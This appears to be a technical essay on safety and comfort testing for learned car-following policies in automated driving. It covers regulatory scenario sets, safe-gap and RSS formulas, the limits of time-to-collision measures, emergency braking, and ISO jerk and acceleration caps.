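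Harsh braking is as rare in long tests in natural-looking traffic as it is in the recordings. *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages* (2021) describes a ten-hour simulated drive behind lead vehicles similar to those in training. The lead vehicles drove at 17 to 40 m/s, with accelerations of up to 2 m/s² in either direction, and braked harshly, at 3 to 6 m/s², about once an hour. The drive therefore contained about ten harsh braking manoeuvres, none of them at the physical limit. The 450-run grid contains dozens of full stops at the limit and takes a few seconds to run.

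Liu, Ma and Lai (2024) provide the most instructive figures on changing the lead vehicles, in *Dynamic Car-Following Model with Jerk Suppression for Highway Autonomous Driving*. They trained policies on 70 per cent of 1,341 car-following episodes from NGSIM, recorded on the I-80 highway in the United States. They tested the policies first on the remaining 30 per cent, then on 1,881 events of 15 s each from the German highD motorway data. They compared a baseline with a reward based on time to collision (TTC), a version whose safety reward depended on time headway instead, and a version that also limited acceleration to reduce jerk.

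| Version | Average collisions in 1,881 highD events | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15 | 0.8% |
| New safety reward | 8.5 | 0.45% |
| New safety reward with jerk limits | 43.25 | 2.3% |

Testing on NGSIM data alone would have led to choosing the wrong version of the policy. On that data, neither the baseline nor the version with jerk limits had any collisions, and the version with limits looked better because it had less jerk and a slightly shorter headway. On the German data, it was the worst of the three versions, with five times as many collisions as the same policy without the limits. Liu and colleagues call this a slight increase and suggest that the limits slow the response in emergencies.

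The human drivers in the highD recordings followed the same leaders without colliding, so these were ordinary situations and the collisions were avoidable. The reinforcement-learning policy in FollowNet, which Chen and colleagues trained on highD, had no collisions. Its reward was different, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the view that the unfamiliar data caused the collisions. The exact averages may be unreliable. Liu and colleagues say they trained five models of each version, but five whole numbers cannot average 8.5 or 43.25. These averages would be possible with four models, so at least one seems to be missing.

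They also widened the range of the leader's speed in the NGSIM test, which is an easier way to make leaders unfamiliar. When they widened it by 50 per cent, to between 1.5 and 37 m/s, the policies with the new safety reward still had no collisions, while the baseline averaged up to 2.4. At 90 per cent, the worst averages were 46 and 47 collisions, and the advantage had almost disappeared. Increasing the difficulty until both policies fail is a good way to compare them, because two policies with no collisions can still have different safety margins.

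### Official scenario sets

Regulators face the same choice of scenarios. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes vehicle rules that many countries apply. Which rule is relevant to a car-following policy depends on who is responsible for the driving. *UN Regulation No 171* (UNECE, 2024) covers driver assistance that steers and controls speed together. Drivers using such systems "always remain responsible for vehicle control" (UNECE, 2024, introduction to the proposal) and must watch the road at all times. A policy that controls only speed is ordinary adaptive cruise control (ACC), and the standard ISO 15622 limits its deceleration and jerk.

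UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which UNECE describes as "in primary control of the vehicle" when activated. The original version allowed these systems to operate at up to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. The amended text specifies tests on tracks and public roads and gives guidance on judging how difficult a test is. An annex with guidance on critical traffic disturbances covers cut-in, cut-out and hard braking by the leader, all from the list above. It treats each as a range of speeds, distances and decelerations, much like the grid for the cut-in.

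ISO 34502, published in 2022, gives manufacturers a procedure for deriving such scenarios for automated driving on motorways. It covers three sources of danger: perception errors, the behaviour of other traffic, and disturbances to the vehicle itself, such as those caused by a slippery road. For a vehicle that keeps its lane, the traffic part consists of other vehicles cutting in, cutting out, accelerating or decelerating. A simulation with exact gap measurements and perfect brakes, like that of Hart and colleagues, covers only the traffic part.

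The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) is the rule in force for fully automated vehicles in the EU, and its current version dates from March 2026. It distinguishes normal traffic, critical traffic and technical failures, and an annex lists traffic scenarios to consider and principles for deriving more. The latest amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), adds detailed scenarios for automated parking at up to 30 km/h and leaves the pass and fail criteria to the approval authority. It does not change the tests for following a lead vehicle on the road.

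The newest rule is UN Regulation 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). UNECE's vehicle forum adopted it on 24 June 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). It covers automated driving systems in general and relies less on a fixed list of tests. The manufacturer has to build a safety case, a documented argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk, with evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads. The system must at least match a competent human driver, according to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* (2026). The details of how to show this are still changing, and the forum's working party was reviewing a revised guidance document in September 2026, according to session notes at GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

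### Which collisions count as avoidable

The original 2021 text of Regulation 157, which the legal database Lexploria reproduces, refers to a "competent and careful human driver", and the guidance annex defines that driver numerically. The reference driver takes 0.4 s to recognise the risk and another 0.75 s to start braking, then reaches a deceleration of 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) over the next 0.6 s. The automated system must avoid any collision that this driver would avoid.

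Suppose both cars drive at 15 m/s and the leader brakes at 9 m/s², stopping in 12.5 m. The reference driver takes 36.5 m to stop: 17.3 m before braking, 8.5 m while the braking builds up and 10.7 m at full braking. The driver therefore needs a gap of about 24 m. With its default time gap of 1.5 s, the policy aims for 24.5 m, which would let the reference driver stop half a metre behind the leader. Hart and colleagues also trained a version with a time gap of 1 s, which aims for 17 m. The reference driver would crash at that gap.

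In this scenario, Regulation 157 sets a stricter standard than its reference driver does. It requires the system to avoid a collision with a fully braking leader unless another vehicle has just cut in and shortened the gap. To allow for this, the original text sets minimum following distances that rise with speed, from 2 m at 7.2 km/h to 26.7 m at 60 km/h. Interpolation gives a minimum of about 23 m at 15 m/s. The policy's default setting meets this minimum, but the 1 s version does not.

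A later amendment added a second reference driver, developed at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It brakes gently as soon as the situation looks unsafe, whereas the first model brakes only after a clear sign of danger. The choice of model therefore shifts the boundary, because a driver who anticipates danger avoids some collisions that a driver who only reacts does not.

For cut-ins the regulation also contains a simple formula. If the other car holds its speed and its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 s, the system must avoid the collision whenever, at the moment the car enters the lane,

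$$\text{TTC} > \frac{\Delta v}{2 \cdot 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.35\ \text{s}$$

Multiplying both sides of the inequality by the closing speed Δv gives the required gap. It must exceed Δv²/(2·6), the distance needed to eliminate the closing speed by braking at 6 m/s², plus the distance by which the gap shrinks during a 0.35 s delay. The EU rule for fully automated vehicles has a similar threshold, with separate values for vehicles that carry standing passengers. Its new section on automated parking drops the threshold and requires the system to avoid all collisions with anything cutting in, crossing or standing in its path.

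In the cut-in grid, the UN formula requires the system to avoid ten of the sixteen collisions. Three more are physically impossible to avoid. The remaining three are exempt under the formula, but a car that brakes immediately can avoid them with decelerations of 5.0, 6.4 and 5.0 m/s². These three cases reveal the most about a policy with a jerk penalty. A follower that builds up its braking evenly to 9 m/s² over one second, roughly what the reward of Hart and colleagues favours, avoids all ten required collisions but crashes in all three exempt cases. In a simulation without sensor or brake delays, the grid should therefore mark the physical limit, with the regulation's threshold as the minimum the policy has to achieve.

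## Testing safety: emergency braking, gaps and time to collision

In the basic safety test for a car-following policy, the lead car brakes as hard as it can until it stops. Whether the follower hits it depends on the gap the follower kept beforehand and on how soon and how hard it brakes. A tester can use stopping distances to calculate the gap the follower needs and the braking an ideal follower would use, then compare the policy with both as well as check for a collision.

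### The safe gap

Suppose the leader drives at speed v_l and brakes at a constant rate b_l. It stops after v_l²/(2b_l) metres. The follower drives at speed v, continues for a reaction time ρ, and then brakes at a constant rate b. It needs vρ metres for the reaction and v²/(2b) metres for the braking. The gap has to cover the difference between the two cars' distances, plus the margin g_min that should remain at standstill:

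$$g_{\text{safe}} = v\rho + \frac{v^2}{2b} - \frac{v_l^2}{2b_l} + g_{\min}$$

If both cars drive at 15 m/s (54 km/h), the leader brakes at 9 m/s² and the margin is 2 m, the safe gap in metres is:

| Follower's braking | No delay | 0.5 s delay | 1 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 m/s² | 2.0 | 9.5 | 17.0 |
| 7 m/s² | 5.6 | 13.1 | 20.6 |
| 5 m/s² | 12.0 | 19.5 | 27.0 |
| 3 m/s² | 27.0 | 34.5 | 42.0 |
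| 2 m/s² | 45.8 | 53.3 | 60.8 |

The assumptions matter more than the formula. *SECRM-2D* (Shi, Smirnov and colleagues, 2024) uses the same rule to limit a controller's speed to what its gap allows, with a reaction time of one 0.1 s time step and a typical margin of 2 m. If both cars brake equally well, these values permit a gap of 3.5 m at 54 km/h. A report that a policy "kept a safe gap" therefore means little unless the assumed delay and braking rates are given.

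For two cars at the same speed, subtracting the margin and dividing by v gives the safe time gap:

$$T_{\text{safe}} = \rho + \frac{v}{2}\left(\frac{1}{b}-\frac{1}{b_l}\right)$$

The minimum safe time gap grows with speed when the follower brakes less hard than the leader. If the follower starts braking 0.5 s after the leader, and brakes at 5 m/s² while the leader brakes at 9 m/s², the minimum gap is 1.2 s at 15 m/s and 1.8 s at 30 m/s. Under these assumptions, a policy with a constant time gap of 1.5 s is safe only up to 22.5 m/s (81 km/h).

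The formula compares the positions of the two cars after they have stopped, so it can fail if the follower brakes harder than the leader. Suppose both drive at 30 m/s, the leader brakes at 5 m/s², and the follower starts braking at 9 m/s² one second later. Without a margin, the formula gives a safe gap of −10 m, which implies that any gap is safe. But the gap shrinks by 5.6 m before the speeds match, so a follower that started 5 m behind would hit the leader while both were still moving. Shi and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the follower never brakes harder than the leader. In a simulation, the tester can instead check the gap at every time step.

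Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules from the company Mobileye, has a slightly different distance rule. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, assume that the follower may still be accelerating, at up to a rate a, throughout its response time:

$$d_{\min} = \left[v\rho + \frac{a\rho^2}{2} + \frac{(v+a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_l^2}{2b_l}\right]_+$$

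The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. Here b is the least braking the follower must apply, and b_l is the hardest braking assumed for the leader. The rule includes no standstill margin. At 15 m/s, with a = 2, b = 5 and b_l = 9 m/s², it requires 20.9 m for a response time of 0.5 s and 32.4 m for 1 s. If the follower were not assumed to accelerate during the response time, the distances would be 17.5 m and 25 m. Assuming acceleration is reasonable for a policy that may be closing up to its target gap when the emergency begins.

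A gap below the RSS distance is not itself a violation, since another car may have cut in. After the response time, the follower must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. A tester can log how long the gap stays too short and whether the policy brakes as required. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the assumed braking rates trade caution against traffic flow, and they want regulators to set them. If the rule assumed that the leader could stop instantly, every follower would have to treat it as a standing obstacle, and normal traffic would be impossible.

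### How hard the policy brakes

For the full braking at 9 m/s² in their scripted test run, Hart and colleagues give the leader's initial speed only as below 15 m/s. Taking 15 m/s as the upper limit, the follower begins at about its intended gap of 24.5 m. The leader stops after 12.5 m, so the follower has 35 m to stop 2 m short of it. This requires

$$b = \frac{15^2}{2\cdot 35} = 3.2\ \text{m/s}^2$$

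if the follower brakes at once. After a delay of one second it has only 20 m left and needs 5.6 m/s². Braking at the comfortable 2 m/s² would require an initial gap of about 46 m, so no policy at this gap could keep the braking comfortable, as Hart and colleagues point out.

The policy stopped without a collision, and its braking peaked at about 5 m/s². A follower that waited 0.83 s and then braked constantly at 5 m/s² would also stop 2 m short of the leader. The policy probably started sooner and increased its braking gradually, which uses extra distance just as a delay does. Some of this extra distance is unavoidable. If the braking grew at only 2 m/s³, the comfortable limit for jerk, the follower would need 38.7 m to stop and would hit the leader after 37 m.

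Very different runs can end without a collision. A follower that brakes immediately at 3.2 m/s² and one that waits 1.5 s before braking at 9 m/s² both stop 2 m behind the leader. The first has most of its braking ability in reserve, while the second would crash if it waited more than 0.13 s longer. The policy braked at 5 m/s² and falls between the two. It used a little over half of its available braking, but also lost some of the room it started with.

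That 0.83 s loss would matter if worn tyres or a heavy load limited the follower's braking to 4 m/s² while the leader could still brake at 9 m/s². A follower that reacted at once would stop almost 9 m short of the leader, but one that lost 0.83 s would hit it at 5.4 m/s (19 km/h). Hart and colleagues say the policy "makes the best of the situation", which is true only if a gentle build-up of braking is treated as part of the best response.

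If the true speed was lower than 15 m/s, the policy delayed braking for longer. At 12 m/s with a gap of 20 m, immediate braking at 2.8 m/s² would be enough, and a peak of 5 m/s² corresponds to a delay of almost a second.

The same calculation works for any speed v, desired time gap T and delay ρ, if the follower starts at its intended gap:

$$b = \frac{v}{2(T-\rho)+v/b_l}$$

With the same delay of 0.83 s, the version of the policy with a time gap of 1 s would need to brake at 7.5 m/s² from 15 m/s, compared with 5 m/s² for the default version. From 30 m/s, the default version would need 6.4 m/s². These predictions are worth checking because a network may react faster or more slowly in situations that were rare in its training.

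The approach to a standing car at the start of the same run is an easier safety test. The policy began to brake from 15 m/s when the gap fell below 70 m, and decelerated at no more than about 2 m/s². Constant braking at 2 m/s² would have had to begin 58 m away, so the policy left some margin. The deceleration is also evidence that the training code included the 2 missing from the published safety reward formula, since the formula as printed would have favoured braking at about 1 m/s². This evidence is weak because the reward has other terms.

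A full-braking test can reveal failures that ordinary driving does not. Shi and colleagues tested an earlier learned policy, trained with a different algorithm, on a simulated loop road. It crashed in 3 per cent of runs in normal traffic and in 21 per cent when other vehicles braked as hard as they could. In another test, on a model of a real motorway, the same policy had no room to change lanes and crashed in 24 per cent of runs, even though the other vehicles braked at only 3 m/s². Their own controller, which enforces the safe gap, had no crashes in either test.

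### What time to collision misses

Studies often measure safety by time to collision (TTC). *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces TTC to Hayward in 1972 and calls it the most used measure of its kind. TTC is useful when a follower is already approaching a slower vehicle, but it assumes constant speeds, which is wrong in an emergency.

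If two cars both drive at 15 m/s with a gap of 3 m, the TTC is infinite because their speeds are equal. But if the leader then brakes at 9 m/s², a follower that does not react hits it after 0.82 s.

A TTC alarm would come too late here. The TTC falls below 1.4 s, a typical threshold for emergency braking, 0.22 s after the leader starts to brake. Even if the follower brakes at 9 m/s² at that moment, it gets 15 × 0.22 = 3.3 m closer to the leader, which is more than the 3 m gap. Shi and colleagues reject TTC thresholds as a safety criterion because such thresholds give no guarantee in the worst case and the choice of threshold is arbitrary.

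At longer gaps, TTC does respond, but late. The table shows the emergency from the previous calculation, with a starting gap of 24.5 m and a follower that holds 15 m/s without reacting:

| Time since the leader began braking | Gap | TTC | Δv²/(2g) | Braking needed to stop 2 m short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 24.5 m | infinite | 0 m/s² | 3.2 m/s² |
| 0.5 s | 23.4 m | 5.2 s | 0.4 m/s² | 4.1 m/s² |
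| 1 s | 20.0 m | 2.2 s | 2.0 m/s² | 5.6 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 14.4 m | 1.1 s | 6.3 m/s² | 9.0 m/s² |

After half a second, the TTC of 5.2 s looks safe, but the follower already has to brake at twice the comfortable rate. TTC understates the danger because it assumes that the leader holds its speed, and so does the usual formula for required deceleration, Δv²/(2g). The last column accounts for the leader's remaining stopping distance.

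The policy's safety penalty depends on the fourth column and starts only above 2 m/s². A follower that does not react reaches that value after a full second, or after 0.74 s with the formula as printed, so the policy has to learn from later penalties to react earlier. Hart and colleagues observe that it responds to small closing speeds, which the reward does not penalise directly, and they attribute this to its looking ahead.

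A modified TTC that includes the present accelerations reduces the problem. In the 3 m example, it is infinite until the leader brakes, then drops to 0.82 s. Only a measure that assumes the leader brakes immediately can give a warning beforehand. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* lists one, the Potential Index for Collision with Urgent Deceleration, which is the gap that would remain after both cars had braked to a standstill. With equal braking and a reaction time of 0.5 s, the result for the 3 m gap is −4.5 m, which means a collision.

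TTC also does not show how hard the follower has to brake. If the leader holds its speed, the required deceleration is Δv/(2·TTC). At a TTC of 2 s, a follower closing at 2 m/s needs 0.5 m/s², and one closing at 12 m/s needs 3 m/s². In *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2019) counted minimum TTCs below 5 s as dangerous and found them in 8 per cent of cases for their policy, against 35 per cent for human drivers. At 5 s, however, a follower closing at 2 m/s needs only 0.2 m/s², which is not an emergency. The comparison supports the claim that the policy approached other vehicles more cautiously in everyday traffic, but gives little evidence of how it would handle full braking.

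### The policy and the IDM behind recorded leaders

Hart and colleagues simulated the learned policy and the IDM separately, each following the same 15 leaders recorded in the Naples experiments and using default parameters. They computed the time to collision (TTC) at every time step. The lowest value was 1.99 s for the policy and 2.04 s for the IDM. Apart from some values near 2 s, the policy's TTCs were higher than the IDM's.

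The difference between the two minimum values is too small to favour either model. It is half a simulation time step, or about half a metre of gap at a closing speed of 10 m/s. Each minimum also comes from a single moment in all 15 runs. Hart and colleagues attribute the IDM's slightly higher minimum to the slightly larger gap it keeps most of the time, which they call a more defensive driving style.

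This explanation fits the IDM formula, which gives a larger gap than the policy's with the same settings, especially near the desired speed. With a desired speed of 15 m/s, the IDM settles 47 m behind a leader driving at 14 m/s, while the policy's target gap is 23 m. The leaders in the test varied their speed, so the actual differences were probably smaller.

The Naples test let the policy and the IDM each keep its own gap. This is appropriate for comparing their safety in ordinary use, because choosing a larger gap is part of driving safely. The test suggests that the policy is about as safe as the IDM behind these leaders, while following somewhat more closely. A test of which one brakes better would have to start both at the same speed and gap and have the leader brake in the same way.

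### Required deceleration, minimum gap and impact speed

No single number covers the whole range from a calm stop to a crash. The required deceleration, calculated with the leader's stopping distance, can be compared with the maximum the tyres can provide. If it reaches 7 m/s² in a car that can brake at 9 m/s², the situation is serious, whatever happens next. Its highest value during a run shows how far the policy let the danger grow before acting. The deceleration the policy actually applies is also useful, because a policy may brake much harder than necessary.

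The minimum gap is easy to measure and involves no assumptions about braking, but interpreting it requires knowing the speed. A 1 m gap is normal between cars stopped in a queue, but a car travelling at 30 m/s covers that distance in a thirtieth of a second. The minimum gap also doesn't show how hard the follower braked. In the full-braking example, it is 2 m for both the cautious follower and the one that waits 1.5 s.

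Impact speed, the speed difference when the cars touch, distinguishes a minor bump from a severe crash. Even a small error raises it steeply. A follower that brakes at b but has d metres too little room to stop hits a stopped leader at √(2bd). In the 24.5 m example, a follower braking at 9 m/s² must start braking within 1.63 s to avoid contact. If it starts 0.2 s later, it is 3 m short and hits the leader at 7.3 m/s (26 km/h).

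Counting collisions and measuring their severity can rank two policies in opposite orders. Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg (2025), in *How to Brake?*, studied three vehicles in a line and measured harm by the squared impact speed, weighted by the vehicles' masses. In 5,000 simulated emergencies, a rule that chose the best constant deceleration for the middle vehicle had collisions in 85 per cent of runs and an average harm of 9.9. A learned policy whose training the researchers had deliberately stopped early had collisions in 75 per cent of runs, but its average harm was 12.2.

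### The vehicle behind

The follower usually has a vehicle behind it, so braking hard to avoid a collision in front can cause one behind. At 15 m/s, the follower stops in 12.5 m if it brakes at 9 m/s² and in 22.5 m if it brakes at 5 m/s², so the gentler stop gives the vehicle behind another 10 m. Suppose the driver behind is also travelling at 15 m/s, reacts after one second and brakes at 7 m/s². That driver needs a gap of 18.6 m for the harder stop but only 8.6 m for the gentler one. At a gap of 15 m, only the harder stop causes a rear-end collision.

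Chen, Gong and Yang (2025), in *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases*, trained a policy for the middle of three vehicles, using the same algorithm as Hart and colleagues. The policy observes the distance, speed and acceleration of both neighbours, and its reward falls when either comes too close. The baseline responds only to the leader, braking at 7.5 m/s² when the TTC drops below 1.4 s.

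In the main test, the front and rear vehicles each had 20 possible braking rates between 0 and 7.5 m/s². Chen and colleagues simulated each of the 400 combinations 100 times, for a total of 40,000 runs, and counted any gap below 2 m as a collision. They calculated success rates only for combinations in which the front and rear vehicles left enough room for the middle one. The baseline succeeded in 36.77 per cent of these cases and the learned policy in 99 per cent.

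The large difference shows that braking as hard as possible is a poor general response, but the baseline is too crude to show that learning is necessary. It brakes at 7.5 m/s² even if the leader is slowing gently, and some of its "collisions" may be stops with a gap of 1.9 m. A simple rule that braked only as hard as the leader's motion required would be a fairer comparison.

One example also shows how the policy uses its view to the rear. A truck with weak brakes cuts in behind the car while the leader is braking. The policy first accelerates towards the leader to make room for the truck, then brakes hard and avoids hitting either vehicle. This works well in simulation, but on a road it would depend on correctly estimating how hard the truck can brake. An error would turn a possible rear-end collision into one that the policy caused.

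Wang and colleagues used a stronger baseline, the rule that brakes at the best constant deceleration. The three vehicles exchanged their speeds, distances and braking abilities by radio. In each of 10,000 random emergencies, the vehicles started at 18 to 22 m/s and only 5 to 10 m apart.

| Middle vehicle's braking | Runs with a collision | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| Always as hard as possible | 93.9% | 33.6 |
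| Best constant deceleration | 85.2% | 9.9 |
| Learned policy, with the constant rule as fallback | 59.0–59.7% | 5.6–5.7 |

The range in the last row covers two training algorithms. The fallback predicts the harm from the learned braking and switches to the constant rule if the rule would cause less. Here, varying the braking during the stop prevents many collisions that no constant deceleration could, but most runs still end in a crash because the gaps correspond to half a second of driving or less. Keeping larger gaps would improve safety more in this situation.

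The policy of Hart and colleagues has no information about the traffic behind it, so it cannot balance the risk of hitting the car ahead against the risk of being hit from behind. A tester can still add a simulated vehicle with a human reaction time behind the car that the policy controls, and record whether the two collide. This would reveal policies that avoid hitting the car ahead by braking later and harder than they need to.

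### Cruise control and automatic emergency braking

In most cars on the road, ACC and automatic emergency braking (AEB) share this task. ACC handles normal traffic with limited braking. AEB brakes hard when a collision is imminent and the driver or ACC has not done enough to avoid it. It has to intervene late enough to avoid false alarms, but early enough for the braking to help.

The full-braking example shows how the ACC and AEB can work together. Suppose the ACC reacts at once and can brake at up to 3 m/s². On its own, it needs 37.5 m to stop but has only 37 m, so the car hits the leader at 1.7 m/s. With an AEB that brakes at 7.5 m/s² once the TTC falls below 1.4 s, the ACC first slows the car to 8.7 m/s. When the car is 12 m from the stopped leader, the AEB takes over and stops it with 7 m to spare. Without the ACC's early braking, the same AEB would leave only about 2 m.

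A 2024 US Department of Transportation rule requires automatic emergency braking (AEB), including pedestrian detection, on new passenger vehicles, separate from any cruise control. According to *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026), the system must intervene at up to 90 mph (145 km/h) when a collision with a vehicle ahead is imminent.

The compliance deadline is 1 September 2029, but the US road-safety regulator NHTSA proposed in November 2026 to move it to 1 September 2031. In NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the agency said the delay was meant to allow a safe rollout, and its administrator said the technology had progressed less than expected. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) opposes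 the delay as unnecessary and dangerous.

Many new cars already have some form of AEB. *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from IIHS, an American institute that tests vehicle safety, reports that 20 manufacturers have fulfilled a voluntary promise to fit it to nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) sold in the United States. They promised only to fit the system, while the federal rule also sets how well it must perform.

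The pass criterion for a learned policy depends on whether the policy is meant to handle emergencies without AEB. A policy meant only for ACC may rely on AEB in the full-braking test, provided the simulation includes a realistic AEB. The policy of Hart and colleagues is meant to handle such emergencies alone, so it has to pass without AEB. Running the scenarios with and without AEB separates its contribution from the policy's. If the combined system never crashes but AEB intervenes in a third of the runs, the policy relies too much on AEB.

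## Testing comfort: acceleration and jerk

When a car brakes, its passengers feel both the deceleration and how quickly it changes, which is the jerk. A comfort test calculates both from the simulated speeds and compares them with limits. The result depends on where the limits come from and how the tester calculates jerk.

### What passengers find uncomfortable

To find out which motions people dislike, de Winkel, Irmak and colleagues (2023), in *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles*, put 23 people in a moving car simulator with their eyes closed. Each person felt 136 short pushes forwards, backwards or sideways, with peak accelerations of 0.4 to 2 m/s² and peak jerks of 1 to 15 m/s³. The participants rated each push with a number and afterwards matched their numbers to words. The highest peak accelerations that still earned each rating, for smooth pushes with a jerk of 8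 m/s³, were:

| Rating | Forward push | Backward push |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.28 m/s² | 0.18 m/s² |
| Very good | 0.56 m/s² | 0.46 m/s² |
| Good | 0.89 m/s² | 0.79 m/s² |
| So-so | 1.23 m/s² | 1.13 m/s² |
| Bad | 1.89 m/s² | 1.79 m/s² |
| Very bad | 2.12 m/s² | 2.02 m/s² |

The policy of Hart and colleagues accelerates from rest at 2 m/s² and brakes for a standing car at up to about 2 m/s². Both values are "very bad" on this scale. The scale may be too harsh for a real ride, because the participants could not see what was coming and said this was itself unpleasant. But 2 m/s² is near the upper end of ordinary driving. The 99th percentile of acceleration was 2.2 m/s² in city traffic that the researchers recorded in The Hague.

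More surprisingly, an extra 1 m/s³ of jerk improved the rating by 0.05 steps on the seven-step scale, while an extra 1 m/s² of peak acceleration worsened it by about 2.3 steps. Higher jerk reduced discomfort for 12 participants and increased it for 6.

In this experiment, a push with more jerk was also shorter, so the result does not show that jerk is harmless. With a peak of 2 m/s², a triangular push lasts 1 s at a jerk of 8 m/s³ but only 0.53 s at 15 m/s³. Some participants said the shortest pushes were over too quickly to matter, while others disliked the stronger kick. The experiment also provides little evidence about sustained braking, because even the longest pushes lasted only about 2.5 s and reversed direction halfway, whereas a stop from 15 m/s at 2 m/s² takes 7.5 s. Still, the results suggest that a comfort test should report acceleration as well as jerk, especially for a policy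 whose reward penalises only jerk.

Later studies also mix up thresholds when they reuse them. *PALCAS* (Ibork, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a study of learned lane changes, rewards accelerations below 1.47 m/s² and cites the simulator experiment for that number. But the number is the top of the acceptable range in Hoberock's 1976 survey of public transport, which de Winkel and colleagues mention as background. Hoberock gives that figure for steady acceleration and considers jerks above 2.94 m/s³ unlikely to be acceptable.

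### The caps for adaptive cruise control

ISO 15622, the international standard for ACC, limits acceleration and jerk for systems on the road. Its second edition, written for motorway driving, capped automatic deceleration at 3.5 m/s², averaged over 2 s, and acceleration at 2 m/s² (ISO, 2010). It also capped negative jerk, the rate at which braking builds up, at 2.5 m/s³, averaged over 1 s.

A separate standard, ISO 22179, covered systems that work down to a standstill. In the current edition of ISO 15622, ISO (2018) took over its requirements "with minor changes". The caps in ISO 22179 depend on speed:

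| Speed | Deceleration | Negative jerk | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 5 m/s² | 5 m/s³ | 4 m/s² |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 3.5 m/s² | 2.5 m/s³ | 2 m/s² |

De Winkel and colleagues give these caps, assigning the looser ones to 20 m/s and the stricter ones to 5 m/s. They probably swapped the two speeds, because the stricter caps match those in the 2010 motorway standard. If the speeds are corrected and the caps change linearly between them, a car at 15 m/s may brake at up to 4 m/s² and increase its braking at up to 3.3 m/s³.

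These caps are far looser than the simulator ratings, and de Winkel and colleagues note that ISO 22179 gives no empirical grounds for them. A policy that meets them may still be unpleasant to ride with. The numbers may change, since ISO is preparing a fourth edition. The draft is dated May 2026 and is open for public comment until 4 August, according to *ISO/DIS 15622* (2026), a page from DIN, the German standards body.

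### How the measurement changes the answer

Testers can calculate jerk from one time step to the next or average it over a longer period. Going from full acceleration to full braking within one 0.1 s step produces a jerk of −110 m/s³, or −11 m/s³ when averaged over one second. Only the one-second figure is comparable with the ISO cap.

Averaging can also hide a bad ride. The average jerk over one second depends only on the accelerations at the start and end of that second. Suppose a policy alternates between 0 and −1 m/s² at every 0.1 s step. The car shudders, with a jerk of ±10 m/s³ at each step. But its acceleration is the same at any two moments one second apart, so the average jerk is zero and the car passes. A tester should report the step-by-step jerk alongside the ISO average.

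For recorded driving, the step-by-step figure has the opposite problem. An error of 0.1 m/s² in the measured acceleration can produce a false jerk of 2 m/s³ when the step is 0.1 s. If the recording contains only positions, an error of 1 cm can produce a false jerk of up to 80 m/s³. Researchers therefore smooth such data first, and the amount of smoothing affects the result. In a large study of everyday driving, Feng and others found that the 99th percentile of jerk was 2.6 m/s³. They averaged the acceleration over 1 s and then calculated jerk over 0.3 s, and de Winkel and colleagues suspect that this removed some uncomfortable jolts. De Winkel and colleagues also describe a Swedish study of sideways motion in trains, where changing the filter raised the jerk threshold from 0.42 to 1.18 m/s³.

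Smoothing the data matters when a study compares a simulated policy with human drivers. In their work on velocity control, Zhu and colleagues found jerks between −5 and 5 m/s³ for their policy and between −10 and 10 m/s³ for the recorded drivers. They used a cleaned-up version of the recordings, but some of the drivers' jerk may still be measurement error, which the simulated car does not have. Applying the same filter to both would make the comparison fairer, though it would not remove all the error.

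Comfort results also depend on whether they are reported as a percentile or a maximum. In a 100 s run with 0.1 s steps, the 99th percentile excludes the ten worst steps, which total one second, long enough to contain the whole onset of an emergency stop. The maximum includes those steps, but it can come from a single odd step and tends to rise with test length. Reporting both, along with the share of time spent above the limit, avoids most misunderstandings.

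### Separate limits for normal and emergency driving

Even a perfect driver has to exceed comfort limits when the car ahead brakes at full force. If a test pools all driving, a policy can score badly on comfort because it stopped properly in an emergency, or score well because hours of calm driving outweigh its jolts.

The standards for cruise control focus on normal driving. In the ISO 22179 stopping test for full-speed-range systems (ISO, 2009), the leader brakes from 10 m/s at only 2.5 m/s². A follower at the shortest permitted time gap, 1 s, can stop 2 m behind the leader by braking at 1.8 m/s² if it reacts at once. The comfort limits should apply in full to a test like this.

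The tester should decide which scenarios count as emergencies before running them, based on how hard an ideal follower would need to brake. If the tester judged by what happens during the run, hard braking caused by the policy's own mistakes could be excused. For example, if the policy approaches a standing car from 200 m away and brakes too late, the last few seconds are an emergency only because of the policy, so the hard braking should count against its comfort.

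Hart and colleagues roughly follow this division. They report that jerk in their scripted run left the comfortable range of ±1.5 m/s³ only at the start of the emergency stop.

Their reward, however, uses 2 m/s³ as the comfortable jerk, and they do not explain why the validation uses 1.5. A car that stays within 1.5 m/s³ also stays within 2, so the mismatch does not weaken the result. It does not affect the training either, because the jerk penalty, 0.004 × (jerk/2)², equals 0.001 × jerk², and a comfort value of 1.5 with a weight of 0.00225 would give the same reward. The penalty rises smoothly, with no threshold at 2 m/s³, so the "comfortable jerk" is only a scaling factor. The test limit does decide whether the policy passes, so a tester should fix it before seeing the results, to avoid choosing one that fits them.

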